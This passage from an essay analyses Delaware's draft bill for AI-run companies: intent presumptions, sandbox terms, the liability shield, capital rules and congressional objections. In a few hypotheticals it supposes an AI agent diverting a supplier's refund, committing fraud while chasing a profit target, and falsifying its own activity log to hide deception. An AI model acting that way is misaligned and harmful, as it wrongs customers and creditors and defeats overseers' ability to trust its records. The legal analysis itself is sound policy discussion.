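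Boeglin could reply that a severe penalty is enough. This would keep both of those laws and drop the rule against jaywalking, which seems about right. It would also drop minor offences that become serious in large numbers. Pouring a tin of paint down a storm drain may bring only a small fine, but if a million agents each arranged this, they would pollute many rivers. O'Keefe et al. start from core areas of law, so their approach does not depend on how often people have been caught, but somebody still has to decide which areas are core.

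The number of laws may also be less of a problem for AI than for people. No person can read hundreds of thousands of provisions, but an AI could check a planned act against all of them. It would still have to deal with laws that conflict and laws, like the speed limit, that nobody applies literally.

Another difficulty is that many laws depend on a person's state of mind. Taking another traveler's laptop from an airport security tray is not theft if it was a mistake. Suppose an AI agent that pays a company's bills diverts a supplier's refund into the company's own account. To call this theft, a court would need a way to determine what the agent intended. Kolt and colleagues warn that concepts such as intent may not suit AI systems. They also mention California's and New York's laws on frontier AI, which refer to conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed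 it. That wording avoids saying that an AI can commit a crime, but the question of intent remains because theft by a human requires it.

The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill for AI-run companies, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would have courts presume that an AI agent intended its acts and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. Courts would also presume that the agent knew any fact it possessed or could derive from its structure, abilities and training.

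The presumption about intent is sensible because a court could treat the diverted refund as deliberate without looking inside the model. An agent could also apply the same test before acting, since it can probably predict consequences more easily than it can report its own intentions. But the presumption about knowledge is very broad. An agent that sold a generator with a recalled part might count as knowing about the recall because its training data included a notice of it.

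### The Delaware plan

The bill began with a 2025 resolution of the state legislature, House Joint Resolution 7. In response, the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) formed a subcommittee to design a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial under relaxed rules. Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, set up a group to work out its structure. The news site GovTech reported that Patibanda-Sanchez had told the commission that an AI agent probably could not start a limited liability company (LLC) under existing rules because of the "human touches" built into them. The bill's principal drafter was John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer in Wilmington, according to the local news outlet Spotlight Delaware. Norm Ai leads a partnership with the state that is developing the framework for companies that want to take part.

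The bill would create the artificial intelligence company (AIC). The draft of June 2, 2026 sets these terms:

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Management | An AI agent runs the business. If the AIC loses its agent, the owner runs it and must appoint a new one within 30 days |
| Ownership | A single "member", which during the trial must be a Delaware entity and not an individual |
| Capital | The member must keep the AIC's assets above its liabilities plus a minimum set by the secretary of state |
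| Activity log | The agent must document every action in a signed record |
| Liability | The member does not owe the AIC's debts, with exceptions for fraud, wilful lawbreaking and business outside the AIC's stated purpose |
| Customers | Only companies and other organisations, not individuals |
| Duration | Up to 24 months for each test and 30 months for the whole sandbox |

An AIC could pursue any lawful purpose except banking. When Spotlight Delaware asked whether that could include a small nuclear power plant, Zeberkiewicz said "fair enough", but did not believe any company would try it. Under the draft, a committee would decide whether to allow such a company. Its ten voting members would include the secretary of state, the attorney general and the chief justice of the state's supreme court. The committee could exempt applicants from particular regulations if the agency in charge agreed,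 but not from criminal or consumer protection law. Applicants would have to swear they could shut their agent down.

Nay and the secretary of state defended the plan in a *Fortune* article on July 14. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue that a ban would fail because several states' laws do not clearly prevent an AI from running a company now, and because the activity would move offshore. They say that giving an autonomous system a legal identity would make its conduct traceable and create an entity that can be sued for damages. They also present the plan as a form of alignment, calling democratically determined law "the ultimate source of AI alignment".

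The argument about damages is reasonable, but the claim about alignment does not follow from it. The draft does not require an AIC's agent to have learned any law or to refuse unlawful instructions. The member has to summarise the agent's training and comply with all laws it is not exempt from, but an agent with no legal training could run an AIC if the committee approved it. The plan relies mainly on liability and supervision, which is closer to Casey's argument about commercial incentives than to Nay's argument about understanding. It also depends on the kind of enforcement that Nay's research proposal sets aside.

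Objections to the plan are therefore not objections to law-informed AI. An AIC with too little capital could leave its creditors unpaid even if its agent understood the law perfectly. A successful trial could also show that the capital rules worked without showing that the agents had learned anyone's values.

### Objections to the Delaware plan

On October 26, James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, to ask for documents about the plan. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that Comer wanted details of safety assessments and industry involvement, and warned that the investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. The main complaint, according to Le Fil IA's *Pas d'humain aux commandes* (2026), was that the AIC would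 help human owners escape responsibility for reckless or harmful acts by their AI. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, similarly told the *Financial Times* that the liability shield appeared too generous and lacked a well-developed justification.

Zeberkiewicz justifies this by comparing an AIC to any LLC, which people form so that they are not automatically liable for its debts. But if the human manager of an LLC defrauds a customer, the customer can usually sue the manager personally as well as the company. An AIC's manager is software with no money of its own, so the victim has one fewer defendant. Still, if AI agents can already run ordinary LLCs, as Nay argues, those LLCs may also lack a human manager to sue, and an AIC would at least have to keep a minimum amount of capital and a log. The sandbox is voluntary, though, so careful companies might join it while careless ones carry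 on without its safeguards.

The exceptions to the shield may not fill the gap. The member is liable if it "used the AIC to engage in fraud", but the agent might commit fraud on its own initiative while pursuing a profit target set by the member. The draft would presume that the agent and the AIC had the relevant knowledge, but not that the member did. A court would have to decide whether setting the target and leaving the agent alone amounted to using the AIC for fraud. The victim might instead sue the member for carelessness, since the draft lets other law impose liability for a member's own conduct.

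The capital rules could make the liability shield much weaker than either side suggests. Suppose the minimum capital is $1 million, and an AIC with $2 million in assets and no debts loses a lawsuit for $20 million. To be adequately capitalised again, it would need more than $21 million in assets, so the member would have to add over $19 million. The draft requires members to make such contributions and lets creditors enforce the requirement, which would make the member pay for most of the damage. Yet the draft also provides that members are not liable for an AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise", which, read literally, contradicts that requirement. Even if the requirement prevailed, the member might be an LLC with few assets left. Applicants must prove that they are adequately capitalised, but that does not guarantee they could cover a loss of this size.

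Independent scholarship gives some support to the plan's general aim. In *Agents, Inc*, the legal scholar Kevin Werbach argues that existing tort, contract and agency law cannot close the accountability gap that AI agents create. Werbach thinks the law needs ways to identify who is responsible, trace causes and make sure funds are available. The AIC's registration, log and capital rules address these needs, but Werbach's argument is not about Delaware's bill and gives no reason to shield owners.

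Transparency is another concern, and the title of Comer's news release, carried by Targeted News Service, alleged a lack of it. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez promise to test AI-run commerce "in daylight", but the draft exempts the records that companies submit from public disclosure, as Quinn (2026) also noted in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*. Other agencies could see the records, and the committee would have to publish a final report, but outside researchers would have no right to read the logs. The logs would also be weak evidence because the agent writes them itself, and an agent that was deceiving its customers might also falsify its logs.

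Comer also feared that companies might be using state AI initiatives to capture regulators and shut out competitors, according to Le Fil IA. There are some grounds for this concern. Patibanda-Sanchez, who promoted the plan alongside the founder of the firm leading its industry framework, would chair the committee, appoint two of its members and set the minimum capital. Companies could not challenge the committee's admission decisions in court. The state also has a financial interest, since company taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue. But at the proposed annual tax of $1,000, even 10,000 AICs would add only $10 million. None of this shows that Norm Ai would get favourable treatment, and Spotlight Delaware found it unclear whether any large company had asked for the plan.

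Meyer's office said it was reviewing Comer's letter, TechSpot reported. As of November 19, according to Quinn, nobody had introduced the bill in the state legislature. Cyndie Romer, a state representative on the subcommittee, expects the legislature to take it up next year. The bill will need a three-fifths vote in each house because it imposes a tax. Before any AIC exists, legislators could still decide who should pay in a case like the $20 million one.
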